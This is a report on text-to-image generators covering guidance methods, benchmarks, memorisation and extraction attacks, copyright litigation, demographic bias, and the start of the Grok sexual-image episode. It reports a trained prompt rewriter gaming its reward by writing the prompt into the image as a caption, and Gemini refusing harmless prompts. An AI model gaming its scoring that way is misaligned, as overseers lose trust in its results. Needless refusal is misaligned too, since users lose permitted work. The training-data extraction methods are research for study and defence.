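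*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) keeps the guidance formula but replaces the prediction made without a prompt with one from a smaller or less trained version of the same model, given the same prompt. The weaker model tends to make the same mistakes, only larger, so exaggerating the difference between the two predictions should correct mistakes rather than push the image towards the most typical example of the prompt. In one test, the researchers deliberately damaged a model and guided it with a more badly damaged copy. The copy had an FID of 9.73, but the guided model reached 2.56, as good as the undamaged model. They warn that real models don't have such convenient faults. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that their analysis covers this method too. If so, the method also draws images towards a central one, though perhaps less strongly.

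### Noise on the text and blended captions

CADS, a method by Sadat and colleagues, obscures the prompt with random numbers during the early steps. At guidance strength 9, it raised Stable Diffusion's recall, a measure of variety, from 0.25 to 0.37. When the team instead lowered the guidance strength early on, variety increased less.

Like CADS, GAN-INT, the 2016 method of training on blended captions, gave a generator embeddings that no caption had produced, but only during training. After training, the generator received a user's prompt unchanged, so any variety had to come from the noise. CADS needs no training and changes the embedding every time the model makes an image.

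A diffusion model can also correct an image while generating it. The 2016 generator produced its image in one pass, so a disturbed embedding would have affected the finished picture. With CADS, the later steps use the exact prompt and can turn whatever has formed into a red bird.

The correction is incomplete. In *T-DIG*'s tests on four newer models, CADS lowered VQAScore by 0.03 to 0.08 and predicted preference by 14% to 24%. A composition that forms without regard to the prompt may not have a suitable place for everything in the prompt. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) reports CADS separately from its main comparison for this reason.

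### Choosing or writing a varied batch

Other methods work on several images together. One approach generates many candidates and keeps a set of images that match the prompt but differ from one another. Particle guidance instead makes the images in a batch repel one another as they form. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports that, on a four-step version of FLUX.2, particle guidance raised the Vendi score from 2.14 to 2.36 with almost no loss of agreement with the prompt, but increased the time from 0.14 to 0.45 seconds. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) points out that both approaches are poorly suited to fast models, which offer few steps at which to intervene and lose the speed gained from distillation if they must generate many candidates.

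*T-DIG* tested candidate selection, CADS and its own rewriting method on the same requests. It trained its rewriter with reinforcement learning to increase variety in the requested aspect, with penalties for images that matched the original prompt less well or looked worse. These are the results for Qwen-Image:

| Method | Variety in the requested aspect | Text agreement (VQAScore) | Predicted preference (HPSv3) |
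|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.124 | 0.889 | 11.55 |
| Best 4 of 128 candidates | 0.168 | 0.885 | 11.43 |
| CADS | 0.293 | 0.808 | 8.76 |
| Four rewrites, untrained rewriter | 0.268 | 0.859 | 10.92 |
| Four rewrites, trained rewriter | 0.379 | 0.859 | 10.84 |

Selection barely reduced image quality but added little variety, since it can only choose among images the model already makes. It also took 3 to 22 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, depending on the model. The trained rewriter increased generation time by only 6% to 12% for Qwen-Image and the Stable Diffusion models.

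The comparison is biased towards rewriting, because only the rewriters were given the aspect the user wanted to vary, and one of them had been trained on the same score the table reports. But this trained rewriter also did best in a test with no requested aspect. On Qwen-Image, each 0.1 of added variety lowered its VQAScore by 0.006, compared with 0.019 for lowering guidance and 0.029 for CADS. People also rated the sets from 1 to 10 for variety in the requested aspect. The trained rewriter, at half strength, averaged 7.4 to 8.3 across the four models, while ordinary sampling averaged 2.4 to 3.9.

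The penalties were essential. When the team rewarded only variety on FLUX.2 [klein], the images stopped following the prompt, and VQAScore fell to 0.228. With penalties for poor agreement with the prompt and for long prompts, the rewriter learned to raise the agreement score by having the original prompt written inside the picture as a caption. A further penalty, for images that people would like less, stopped that. Even the final version couldn't reliably vary camera angle or framing, because the image model didn't respond consistently to such instructions.

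## What can image generators do now, and where do they still fail?

At the end of 2026, the best image generators make photorealistic pictures with legible text in several scripts, keep the same people recognisable from one image to the next, and edit uploaded photographs from written instructions. They still fail most of the hardest prompts, such as those requiring an exact count, a calculation or correct physics. Open-weight models are about a year behind the best closed ones in blind votes, and the open-weight model tested most fully on the hardest prompts gets very few right.

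OpenAI reported that its users were making more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026) and 4 billion by 4 November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). The second figure, about 6,600 images a second, explicitly includes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a little of the growth may come from counting more products. Neither figure covers other companies' systems or the open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

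### What users can ask for

Legible text is one of the clearest advances. It had been a problem for years until Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025). ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* describes its text in non-Latin scripts as nearly flawless and says it can make up to eight coherent images from one prompt. Google's Nano Banana 2 can also translate text within an image. In one example from Raisinghani's *Nano Banana 2* (2026), the user asks for a wildlife sign in English, then has the model move the scene to India and translate the sign into Hindi.

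Generators can also place many objects as asked. One of OpenAI's demonstration prompts specifies a grid with six items per row. One row contains a toilet, a subway token, a mute icon, a bottle of perfume, a dragonfly and a skateboard helmet. Nano Banana 2 can keep up to five characters and 14 objects consistent within one project, which is enough for a storyboard. It produces images at resolutions up to 4K. The faster of OpenAI's two current models takes as little as six seconds to generate an image at its lowest quality setting.

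Most of these claims come from the developers, who choose their own examples. Independent tests confirm that general quality has improved but show that following a prompt exactly is much harder.

### Which images people prefer

Much of the independent evidence comes from blind votes between pairs of images, like those on Arena. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated 165 models this way in September 2026, before Images 2.6 came out. The last column below uses the standard Elo formula to convert each rating gap into the share of votes the top model should win.

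| Model | Released | Weights | Elo | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Sep 2026 | Closed | 1195 | – |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | Aug 2026 | Closed | 1153 | 56% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Feb 2026 | Closed | 1124 | 60% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Nov 2025 | Closed | 1100 | 63% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Sep 2026 | Open | 1035 | 72% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Nov 2025 | Open | 1000 | 75% |
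| DALL·E 3 | Sep 2023 | Closed | 776 | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Oct 2022 | Open | 455 | 99% |

Image generators have clearly improved since 2022, but the top models' scores differ little. OpenAI's second model, Flare, scored 1189 and is effectively tied with Sunburst, given margins of error of about nine points either way.

Elo ratings can be compared only within one version of one leaderboard. GPT Image 2 was rated 1339 in the June version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and 1171 in September, and its rivals' ratings dropped as well. The gap between two models also depends on who votes and which prompts are used. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a 79-point lead over the company's previous model on Arena, which implies winning 61% of votes between the two. On Artificial Analysis, the same models are 45 points apart, which implies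 56%.

In the last full week of November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's board in 11th place with 1296 points, the highest position for a Chinese model, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. But preference votes are a poor test of accuracy, since a voter who likes an image of a flock is unlikely to count the birds.

### Tests that have become too easy

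Compositional benchmarks measure how often generators produce the objects and attributes a prompt describes. The best known is GenEval, which has 553 prompts. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), each prompt describes a single object, two objects, a specific number of objects, an object in a given colour, two objects in given positions, or two objects in different colours. Object-detection software then checks the image. A larger benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, has 2,394 prompts in its validation set and adds shapes, textures, depth and complex scenes.

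Neither benchmark has a category for negation, such as "a branch with no bird on it". This gap matters because captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so training on them probably does little to teach a generator to leave things out.

GenEval no longer separates the best models. Scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models, and *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines an image over several attempts, reached 0.94. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in GenEval's scoring. In a check described in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged that some did satisfy the prompt, including on counting, colour and position. *EPIC* therefore relies mainly on GenEval2, the harder successor on which NVIDIA tested its planning system.

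Models are also improving on newer tests. GPT-Image-2 already scores 74.6% under strict scoring on GenExam, a set of drawing tasks from subjects such as music and biology. Nano Banana Pro passes 53.7% of MathGen, which covers angles, functions, sets and counting.

### What the best models still get wrong

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, set out to find prompts that the best models still fail. With help from AI, they wrote 801 prompts, each with at least one requirement that is very hard to draw but possible to check by looking. Examples include:

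- a compass on a boat, with the needle pointing at the setting sun
- 23 dice that add up to 131
- a printed page with 12 lines of rhyme, all ending in "-ation"
- water jets that start at different heights and land in different places
- a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score.

The dice prompt is harder than it looks. Twenty-three dice can total at most 138, so at least 16 of them must be sixes to reach the requested total. A random roll of 23 dice would usually add up to about 80.

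Grading starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice at all, and an image that fails any of them scores zero. For most of the hard questions, software first marks the image, for example by drawing a box around each die or extending the compass needle into a line. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, checks only that the marks are in the right place. An ordinary program then works out the answer by counting the boxes, adding up the dots, or testing whether the line meets the sun. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the image meets every hard requirement.

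| Strict score (%) | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | FLUX.2 [dev] | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 41.5 | 30.4 | 1.4 | 65.4 |
| Unstated calculations | 38.1 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 58.4 |
| Scenes against common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 3.6 | 38.4 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and music | 25.6 | 20.5 | 4.1 | 45.5 |
| Consistency across an image | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 30.0 |
| Quantities and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 40.8 |
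| Physics | 13.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
| Overall | 23.9 | 14.9 | 3.5 | 40.5 |

Nano Banana Pro, the best of the image generators tested, failed about three quarters of the tasks. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so we can infer little from these failure rates about ordinary requests, such as one for a birthday card. The rates may also be slightly too low, because the benchmark drops a task instead of counting a failure when the software can't locate the objects, for example when they overlap too much.

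The order also differs considerably from the blind-vote rankings. Nano Banana Pro was only 11th on Artificial Analysis, while GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which voters liked best, scored 14.9% here. Voters can prefer an image for its light and texture even if the compass in it points the wrong way.

The last column of the table shows GPT-6 Astra, a language model with internet access. It wrote a web page whose code drew the picture, rather than generating an image in the usual sense. Its pictures were less attractive but more accurate, probably because a program can easily repeat an instruction exactly 23 times.

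Much of the difficulty is in working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the overall strict score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The score for unstated calculations rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, presumably because the rewriter could do the arithmetic first. The score for space and perspective fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. A better description doesn't help much if the generator can't draw what it describes. The choice of rewriter also matters, since the specialised PromptEnhancer-32B left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1%.

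Image generators score higher on descriptions of real photographs. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) used the 48 hardest of about 7,000 such descriptions, as rated by a language model. One language model wrote a weighted list of requirements and possible faults for each image, and another decided which applied. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 [pro] 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The scores are so much higher than on *GenOlympiad* partly because an image gets credit for every requirement it meets, including easy ones like snow beside the road.

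The two leaders lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes. The other two garbled text more often, and Ideogram 3.0 also left out parts of the prompt. Given a prompt for a car-shaped mailbox with the address "1118 PRINTERY RD.", all four systems got the lettering right, but FLUX.2 and Ideogram drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels.

That example also shows how unreliable the grading can be. The judge gave FLUX.2 full marks for a sign with exactly the right address, then took off points for garbled or illegible characters on the same sign, a contradiction that lowered the image's score by 11 points out of 100. The judge was a Gemini model, like the winner, although it wasn't told which system had made each image. With 48 prompts, the winner's 2.5-point lead over FLUX.2 means very little, but its lead of more than 16 points over the other two is probably real.

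### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open and closed models matters because a company that runs a closed model can check every prompt and image, while anyone who downloads an open model's weights can use it without those checks.

In the September blind votes, the top 17 models were all closed. The best open-weight model, Qwen-Image-2.1, had about the same rating as Seedream 4.0, a closed model released a year earlier, and was well behind Nano Banana Pro from November 2025. Open models are therefore about 10 to 12 months behind closed ones. Part of the gap comes from developers choosing not to release their best models' weights. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro is stronger than Qwen-Image-2.1, with a rating of 1088, but the leaderboard doesn't list its weights as open.

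Small open models have improved as well. FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, with about four billion parameters, is rated 861, 85 points above DALL·E 3.

On *GenOlympiad*, the gap between open and closed models is much wider. FLUX.2 [dev] got 3.5% of tasks fully right, compared with 23.9% for Nano Banana Pro, and shows little sign of catching up. Its 2024 predecessor, FLUX.1 [dev], also scored 3.5%, although voters would be expected to prefer FLUX.2 [dev] about 71% of the time. OpenAI's models rose from 5.2% to 14.9% over four releases. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers of open models may not have trained them on problems this difficult. However, the comparison leaves out Qwen-Image-2.1, and the open models were run at their default settings.

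The smaller gap is the relevant one for many kinds of misuse, because a fake photograph has to look real but rarely needs details as exact as 23 dice with the right total. FLUX.2 [dev] did about as well as GPT-Image-2.5 on physics, where mistakes might reveal a fake.

### Paid illustration

Generated images cost far less than commissioned work. Artificial Analysis lists GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at about 21 cents per image at its highest setting, and FLUX.2 [dev] at 1.2 cents. But these low prices don't show how many commissions illustrators have lost, since people make many images they would never have paid an artist for.

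Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* describes some uses that compete with paid artists and others that don't. Its reporter, Ina Fried, had used image generators to make football cards for a child's team and colouring pages for parties, which few people would commission. Fried had also used them to design logos, which designers do for money, and had heard strong objections from friends who now compete with these systems. In the same test, a friend used ChatGPT to design a tattoo and then to find a local artist who specialised in that kind of work.

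These are anecdotes from one reporter. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how illustrators' orders and earnings changed after these tools spread with the changes for similar workers whom the tools didn't affect. Sales of stock images would need the same kind of comparison.

### Starting from a photograph

Current systems can take an uploaded photograph of a private person, whose face no written prompt could specify exactly enough, and keep the face while changing almost everything else.

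OpenAI says that Images 2.5 is better at preserving the people in reference photos and at changing only what the user asks for, even over several rounds of edits. Users can also comment on the part of the picture they want to change, or sketch what should go there. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* reports that its model keeps a face recognisable through changes in pose, expression and viewpoint, and can replace an object or update text without altering the rest of the image.

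Fried's test gives some independent support. ChatGPT turned a photograph of Fried's cat, Raven, into new pictures in several styles, and the reporter found that it kept the likeness of people and pets much better than the previous version. For the tattoo, it placed four designs next to the existing one in a photograph of the friend's arm. She circled a part she wanted to change, and ChatGPT revised the design.

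Users have the same control over places and documents. One of Google's example prompts asks for a picture of the Clos Lucé museum and tells the model to search for visual references first, so the user doesn't need to supply a photograph. OpenAI demonstrates a newspaper page that must reproduce a supplied article with every number intact. Changing the date on a photographed letter, or putting a neighbour in a room they have never entered, used to take skill with editing software but can now take just one photograph and a one-sentence prompt.

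## What do generators carry over from their training images?

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, mostly when the training data contain many copies of it. This has led to lawsuits over whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from. Much more often, generators carry over general patterns, so a prompt for "a judge" may nearly always produce a man. Developers have responded by altering users' prompts without showing them the changes, which has caused other problems.

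### How a model can memorise a picture

A diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly would produce nothing but copies. The task amounts to guessing the clean image behind a noisy one. If the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ were the only images that existed, the best guess from a noisy image $x_t$ would be a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_i \rVert^2}{2(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}\right).$$

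As the noise shrinks during sampling, the denominator shrinks too, so small differences in distance produce large differences in weight. One training image eventually gets nearly all the weight, and the sampler produces that image.

The formula also suggests why duplicates are risky. A picture that appears 100 times in the training data has 100 terms in the sum, so it gets 100 times the weight of a single copy. A distinctive caption has a similar effect because it limits the sum to images with that caption. If every image captioned with a certain person's name is the same portrait, the average of those images is that portrait.

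Real models mostly don't behave like this, because a network only approximates the perfect solution. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites Bertrand and colleagues' conclusion that models produce new images precisely when the network fails to fit that solution. Researchers don't yet know how or why this failure produces good new pictures.

### Recovering training images

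In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) measured how often models copy their training images. They mainly tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates in the training set, then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total.

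An ordinary caption should give 500 different pictures. If at least ten of them were nearly identical to one another, the team suspected that the model was recalling a training image. Two pictures can seem close merely because both have a grey background, so the program cut each image into 16 tiles and used the pair of tiles that differed most. The team then compared each suspect with the training images, using the distance

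$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i - b_i)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values and the result lies between 0 and 1. They counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 changes it by about 0.02.

This rule identified 94 copies. The team then checked the 1,000 likeliest candidates by eye and found another 13, which makes 107, although the paper gives the total as 109. That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, and the team had picked the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Because the search favoured duplicated images, this alone doesn't show that rarer ones are safe, so the team also tried the 10,000 most unusual images in the collection and recovered none of them.

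Imagen, a larger Google model, copied more, which Nasr and colleagues attribute to its greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. The same method recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training data and three of the 500 most unusual ones. Those three each occurred only once, so removing duplicates can't prevent all copying.

Of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% carried a copyright notice that explicitly restricted their use. The count excludes imitations of style and new pictures of real people, such as the model's recognisable image of Barack Obama, which matched no particular photograph.

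The team also trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images. These included copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection. Diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs. The team then tested for a weaker kind of leak, in which an attacker who already has a picture can tell that it was in the training data. As image quality, measured by FID, improved during training, the share of training pictures detected rose from 7% to nearly 100%, while wrongly flagging only 1% of other pictures.

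*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) then introduced an attack that needs much less computation and exploits what a model produces in a single denoising step. The attack recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", which reproduce most of a training image but differ in part. These appear even in systems whose developers removed duplicate training images, and detecting them requires masking the part that varies.

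These attacks don't mean that ordinary users will often run into copies. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier attacks relied on outside help, such as known captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering. But a user who happens to type a memorised caption can get a copy without such help, and may not realise it.

### When memorisation begins

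Memorisation seems to begin late in training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that several kinds of diffusion model, including Stable Diffusion, got steadily better at making new images before they began to memorise, even when they had far more parameters than they needed. Stopping training early enough should therefore preserve most of the quality while avoiding most of the copying.

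How early training must stop to avoid memorisation depends on the size of the dataset. In theory, the training time before memorisation grows in proportion to the number of images, so ten times as many would delay it tenfold. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) found it hard, even on CIFAR-10, to set up a model that made good images and also memorised within a manageable amount of training. It conjectures that most practical datasets are large enough that training ends before memorisation starts.

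This seems to conflict with the copies from Stable Diffusion, but a model trains 100 times as often on an image that occurs 100 times. It could therefore start memorising a few pictures early and never memorise the rest. Imagen's three unique images fit this explanation less well, though the model has few similar pictures to blend with an unusual one.

A model's size also affects whether it copies its training images. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) compared the training loss of a model that memorises with that of one that generalises. The point where the memorising model's loss became lower predicted the size at which trained models switched to copying. They used synthetic and simplified image data, so developers can't use the result to choose a safe size for a commercial system.

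Removing duplicates remains the best-supported precaution. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) notes a clear correlation in Stable Diffusion between how often an image is duplicated and how easily an attacker can extract it. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one image can affect the model, offers a stronger guarantee in principle, but in the 2023 experiments, existing privacy methods reduced image quality too much. Developers can also plant marked test images, called canaries, and check whether the model reproduces them, though this may underestimate leakage in models that leak little.

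### Does a model contain copies?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. With fewer than six parameters per image, it can't hold them all in recognisable form. Yet it can regenerate about a hundred of them, so its parameters must contain information about those. The model could therefore reasonably be said to contain copies of a few training images, but not of the vast majority.

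The English High Court considered the question in a case that Getty Images, a picture agency, brought against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty originally claimed that Stability had infringed copyright by training on millions of Getty's pictures. As the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains, Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over copied outputs, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

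Getty was left with a narrower claim under a British law that forbids importing or distributing an "article" that the importer has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". The law also covers articles made abroad if making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training had involved copying its pictures, so the resulting model was an infringing copy even if no pictures remained inside it. Stability replied that an article had to be a physical object, and that a model containing no copies of the pictures couldn't be an infringing copy.

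On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be purely electronic, but agreed with Stability that a model that "does not store any of those Copyright Works" isn't an infringing copy. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the two sides had agreed that the model's parameters held no visual information from the training images. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on cases where a model has demonstrably memorised a picture.

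Getty had slightly more success with trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion put Getty's watermarks on some generated images. The judge called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She later allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) reports for Press Gazette that this point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

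A German court reached the opposite conclusion within a week of the High Court's judgment, though in a case about song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, describes the 11 November ruling in favour of GEMA, a music rights society. The court held that memorising lyrics in a language model is an act of reproduction, and so is delivering them to a user. It accepted that Germany's text and data mining exception covers assembling training data, but not the training itself. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal. If other courts apply its reasoning to image generators, evidence of extraction will matter a great deal.

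The oldest case in the United States is *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Sarah Andersen and other visual artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. They argue that the model is an infringing copy because it contains their works in transformed form, and that distributing it amounts to distributing the works. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick found both theories plausible enough to proceed. But JIPEL, a New York University law journal, notes that he made them depend on whether the systems contain the works in some form. The court will examine that question at summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

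The defendants can also rely on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. One factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original, so both sides have been demanding financial records. The court has ordered Stability to list its business customers, and the artists to itemise their income from art for 2020 to 2025. The schedule has been extended repeatedly, and the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World expects no summary judgment before the end of 2027.

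Getty is also suing Stability in California, where it doesn't face the problem of training outside the court's jurisdiction. It alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026, a judge let most of the suit go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The judge decided only that the allegations were legally sufficient.

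### Characters in the output

The film studios' case against Midjourney relies more on the model's output than on what is inside it. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025 and Warner Bros. followed in September, complaining that users can generate characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) contrasts this with most earlier suits against AI developers, which focused on training. The studios also allege unlicensed copying for training.

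Focusing on characters avoids the hardest technical question, whether an output copies a particular training image. A new picture of Darth Vader in a supermarket would not count as a copy under the 2023 extraction test, because it matches no training image, but it can still infringe the rights in the character. Removing duplicate pictures from the training data wouldn't do much to prevent this, because a model trained on thousands of different images of Darth Vader has learned what he looks like the same way it learned what a cardinal looks like.

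Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted characters is fair use. It has also demanded records of the studios' own use of AI, which could show that they too train on unlicensed material. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called this demand a fishing expedition and said the studios want to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not shut down its business (Сизов, 2026).

In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement. It argues that a service isn't liable merely because some customers misuse it, and that the studios haven't alleged that it encouraged them to, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The company relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about internet providers. The studios reply that this decision still allows claims against companies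 that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Unlike an internet provider, which carries pictures that other people made, Midjourney generates the pictures with its own model.

That motion was still pending in mid-October. Meanwhile, the court approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its image model, including captions, to storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that a named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios' experts can then search for duplicates and compare outputs with the originals, which outsiders can't do with most closed models.

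### What the prompt leaves open

Generators rarely copy their training images, but they have to fill in unstated details in every picture of a person. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't mention sex, age or skin colour, so the model bases them on patterns in its training data.

It can also exaggerate those patterns. Suppose that men and women are equally common in the training images, but 60% of the people captioned "doctor" are men. Under the idealised formula for guidance, a strength of 7.5 raises that share to about 95%, as in the example of the bird on the bare branch. The true effect depends on the model and sampler, but even a modest imbalance in the training data can produce a large one in the generated images.

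In 2023, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg compared Stable Diffusion's output with American statistics. They generated 5,100 images, 300 for each of 14 occupations and three terms related to crime. About 3% of the generated judges appeared to be women, while 34% of real American judges are. About 70% of the generated fast-food workers had darker skin, although about 70% of real ones are white. With 300 images per prompt, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

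A larger audit from the same year, *Stable Bias* by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, examined more than 96,000 images from DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, covering nearly 150 occupations. Because generated people have no real sex or ethnicity, the team compared the occupation images with others whose prompts had named a gender and an ethnic group, rather than labelling individuals. The images broadly followed the make-up of the American workforce but under-represented marginalised groups, and DALL·E 2's were the least varied.

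Those figures describe models from 2022 and can't be applied to current ones. Even the direction of a bias can change. When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in 2023, it reported that the people in its images tended to look white, young and female. In its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI reported an improvement on DALL·E 3 by its own assessment, but acknowledged that problems with demographic representation remained. Better training data may not be enough, since tuning on human preferences can narrow the range of faces again, as Chen and colleagues found with FLUX.1-dev.

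### Hidden corrections and the Gemini images

Developers can widen the range of people in generated images without retraining the model by changing the prompt. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2 would produce a more diverse range of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. Users soon tried asking for a person holding a sign, ending the prompt just before the words that should appear on it. Some of the signs read "black" or "female". The system had apparently added those words to the end of the prompt, and the image model had drawn them as lettering.

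In February 2024, such a correction went wrong in Google's Gemini. When users asked for German soldiers from 1943, it drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and its pictures of America's founding fathers were also historically inaccurate. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious, refusing some harmless prompts.

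Many users suspected that Gemini was adding ethnic descriptions to their prompts, but Raghavan mentioned only tuning in his explanation. Either way, the episode shows the weakness of a general rule applied without considering context. A rule that checks only whether a prompt mentions ethnicity will treat "a soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943" alike, although the first leaves ethnicity open and the second almost entirely settles it. The language models that now rewrite prompts should be better at distinguishing such cases, but users who can't see the rewritten prompt can't tell whether an odd result came from the rewriter, the image model or their own wording.

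### Which default is right?

One option is to match reality, so that about a third of generated American judges would be women. This standard is easy to check and stops a model from exaggerating existing inequalities. But a user in another country may need different figures, and no statistics exist for "a beautiful person" or "a trustworthy face". Critics also object that it would repeat today's inequalities in billions of new pictures.

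Another option is to show a wider range of people than the statistics would give. In 2022 OpenAI said it aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which is a very different target from the American workforce. Raghavan argued that Gemini's users come from all over the world and may want a range of people when they ask for football players, for example, while prompts about a particular culture or period should get an accurate answer. It is hard to decide which prompts belong in which group, because a painting of a medieval court could be meant for a history lesson or the cover of a fantasy novel.

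Any such target applies to many images, while a user sees only a few. If a generator drew women as exactly 34% of judges, independently each time, a set of four would still contain only men

$$0.66^4 \approx 19\%$$

of the time. At 3%, it would happen 89% of the time. A single all-male set is therefore poor evidence of bias, and a developer who wants every small set to look balanced has to depart from the statistics.

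Leaving the choice to users respects their intentions best, but most people won't specify the sex and skin colour of everyone in a picture, so the system still needs a default. It can at least show users the rewritten prompt. Someone who asked for a German soldier in 1943 could then delete an unwanted addition before the model generated the image.

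## How much have generators been used to make sexual images of real people and children?

In nine days around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok publicly posted an estimated 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women, many of them altered photographs of real people. This is the best-measured episode of its kind because the images were public. Nobody has a comparable count of the images people make privately with websites, apps and downloadable models. Much of the evidence on images of children comes from a British charity, which found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

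Sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent are called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Sexual images of children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if the child agreed to them.

### The Grok episode

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users can mention the account in a thread, and Grok replies there publicly. In summer 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). In late December, xAI also let users edit photographs, including ones other people had posted on X.

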